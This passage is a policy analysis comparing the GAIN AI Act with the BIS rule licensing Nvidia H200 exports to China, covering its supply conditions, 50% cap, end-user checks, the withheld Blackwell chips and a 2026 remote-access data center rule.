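Under the GAIN AI Act, a single late American order would have prevented Nvidia from certifying, even if the sale to China had nothing to do with the delay. The rule counts a late order only if the export would make an American customer wait. However, the rule covers more products, because it protects orders for any of the seller's "advanced-node integrated circuits", while the act would have protected only orders for comparable products.

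The certifications also differ in timing. The act would have required Nvidia to certify, when it applied, that it had no backlog. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text, the exporter certifies that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay an American one. That is partly a promise about later conduct, so BIS can grant a license during a shortage and rely on the exporter to hold back the chips. The exporter can also apply first and submit the certification any time before shipping. This helps explain how BIS could approve so many H200s during a shortage.

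Moolenaar quickly pointed out a gap in the condition on factories. It refers to foundries, which make processors, but does not mention memory, which was also scarce. Under the rule, a memory shortage counts only if it delays an American order. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three main memory makers, had all said that the shortage would last through 2026. The GAIN AI Act referred more broadly to a "production process, infrastructure, or supply", which could include memory.

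#### The 50% cap

The cap has no equivalent in the GAIN AI Act. The exporter adds up the processing performance of every chip of that model sold to American customers since its launch, and exports to China may not exceed half of that total. Because the chips are identical, this amounts to counting them:

permitted exports to China = 0.5 × US sales since launch

Nvidia can export one H200 to China for every two it has sold in the United States, so exporting the 580,000 that BIS approved would require at least 1.16 million U.S. sales. This ceiling does not reset each year, so if American customers switch to newer chips, it stops rising but does not fall. A chip sold only in China would have a ceiling of zero, which discourages Nvidia from designing special models for that market.

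In a shortage, the act could block nearly every export, while the cap would still let China buy up to half as many chips as Americans had bought. If chips were plentiful, the act would allow unlimited sales, but the cap would still apply.

The BIS cap is closer to Moolenaar's August 2025 proposal to hold China's computing power to 10% of America's. BIS said its conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which resembles his argument about total computing power. But the cap is far more generous than his proposal, and it does not limit China's total because it applies separately to each chip model and does not count the chips China makes itself.

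#### The checks on users

The rule's longest conditions concern who will use the chips. The exporter must confirm that no military or intelligence user will receive them or access them remotely. The exporter must also describe how the buyer screens customers and secures its building, and list the intended cloud customers from China and seven other countries.

One condition goes further than anything in the GAIN AI Act. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Read literally, the condition would prevent a Chinese developer that trained a model on rented H200s from publishing its weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does with its models. American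 officials would find the condition very hard to enforce once the chips were in China.

The rule also treats the same buyer differently depending on where it puts the chips. ByteDance could seek case-by-case review for H200s in Beijing, but its applications for the same chips in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial. The difference is hard to justify on security grounds, since American officials can inspect a data center in Malaysia more easily than one in Beijing. It makes more sense if the administration wanted to authorize a specific trade with China and leave other controls unchanged.

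### Where the conditions came from

Trump's bargaining explains the decision to allow the sales, since he announced them in exchange for a 25% payment and JD Supra describes the January rule as implementing that announcement. The rule also protects American orders, which the bargaining does not explain, because a president who only wanted revenue would have had no reason to limit the volume of sales.

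Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have written the protections without help from Congress, because the rule takes its definitions of military users from existing regulations. In the BIS press release, Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. He did not credit Congress, but officials seldom credit a bill that the White House has just defeated.

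Beijing's resistance to the H200 may have made the conditions easier to accept. A note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) refers to White House adviser David Sacks's claim that China was rejecting the chip. If officials expected few sales, they would have given up little by promising to put Americans first.

The case for congressional influence depends mainly on the similarity between the supply conditions in S. 3150 and those in the BIS rule. Both protect American orders and factory capacity, and both allow for normal delivery times. BIS published its rule about two months after senators introduced the bill, and officials had already argued that the Commerce Department could give Americans priority without a new law. An administration that makes this argument has a reason to adopt the popular part of a bill to weaken the case for passing it. It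 would also leave out the parts it disliked most, and the rule includes neither a right of first refusal nor a mandatory denial.

Congress therefore probably shaped the supply conditions. There is much less reason to credit the GAIN AI Act with the cap or the checks on users, because it contained neither. Some of those checks resemble Moolenaar's August proposal for cloud companies, but screening customers is an obvious safeguard that officials could have thought of themselves.

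Nvidia had a more direct say than legislators, who could influence the rule by publishing a bill. According to Senator Andy Kim's account in Lotz and Pantazi, Teter could help shape the department's rules before it issued them.

Khawam reported that strict licensing terms had delayed shipments by early March, but the terms did not keep BIS from approving large sales. Shipments in 2026 were small mainly because Beijing restricted imports, so legislators should not get credit for the low volume.

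### Why the president withheld Blackwell

In the fall of 2025, the administration refused to sell Blackwell chips to China, as objectors in Congress wanted, but most of the available evidence suggests that officials inside the administration were responsible for the decision.

*Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reports that Trump wanted to discuss Huang's request to sell the chips when he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, but decided against it after aides objected. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told him that the sales would threaten national security, according to TipRanks's summary of the report. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick also opposed the sales. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it names the officials and gives their reasons.

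Trump denied having discussed Blackwell sales with Xi, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). Days later he told CBS that the United States would not let any other country have the most advanced chips, as Alper reported in *Trump says China, other countries can't have Nvidia's top AI chips*. The White House also told federal agencies that it would not permit sales of Nvidia's latest scaled-down chip, of which the company had already provided samples, according to a report in *The Information* that de Sa-Mota summarizes in *Trump Trade* (2025).

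The president may have left future sales open so that he could offer them as a concession later. On November 4 his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration was not interested in selling the most advanced Blackwell chip to China "at this time", The Wire China reported. China was discouraging purchases of weaker Nvidia chips, but that is a poor explanation for withholding Blackwell. If China was holding out for something better, a president eager for a deal had more reason to offer Blackwell.

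Legislators may have helped in ways that the reporting missed. The Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act three weeks before the meeting in South Korea, and Moolenaar had been making Rubio's argument since July. But aides could recognize that Blackwell was powerful without Congress's help, and they do not cite congressional objections in any of these accounts.

The aides' success did little to bind the president. About five weeks after the meeting with Xi, he approved the H200, a chip weaker than Blackwell but far better than the H20. Congress may have had more effect on how long the Blackwell policy lasted than on its adoption. By December 2026, with a ban close to entering the defense bill and senators questioning Huang on television, reversing the policy would have been much harder than a year earlier.

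### The rule on data centers abroad

In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to chips, which Moolenaar's committee had wanted to limit since April 2025. The new rule requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips they know will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000 across a data center or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The equivalent number of chips is small:

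12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 B300s

ByteDance reportedly plans to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which would be about 180 times the threshold if they were B300s. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement.

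BIS did this without the new power over remote access that the Remote Access Security Act would have given it. The rule regulates the chips when they are shipped to the data center or when the data center changes how it uses them. Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", so data center operators may challenge them, and a law would give BIS a firmer legal basis.

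The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations. The statement suggests that other officials had lost patience with the Commerce Department, which fits Bessent's complaint about Megaspeed, and that Commerce wanted the public to know who was responsible for the rule.

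The president's bargaining could have affected the timing of the rule, which came about eight weeks after Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026. Trump would have had reason to wait if he hoped for a successful visit, but no official has said that he delayed the rule. At the time of the visit, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer said that Trump "could take action today" to keep advanced AI technology from China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The White House denied any weakness and told Roll Call that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history."

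Beijing's refusal to admit American chips made the rule more important, though it does not explain why Washington acted. Chinese companies that could not import H200s had more reason to rent chips abroad, and the rule threatened that option too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had taken a smaller step before the scandal. On May 31, it issued guidance telling exporters that they still needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company was putting them in another country. The November rule also covered chips that Chinese companies rented from others.

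BIS released the November rule on November 15, three days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, a post he regained later that month. Morrison Foerster noted that the rule came amid global attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense congressional oversight. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council probably decided the matter, and the scandal gave them the chance to overrule the Commerce Department. Legislators had argued for 19 months that rented chips were a loophole, so once the scandal broke, the administration could expect them to ask why it had not closed the loophole. That made further delay riskier for the administration but did not force it to act, and BIS could still weaken the rule after the public comment period.
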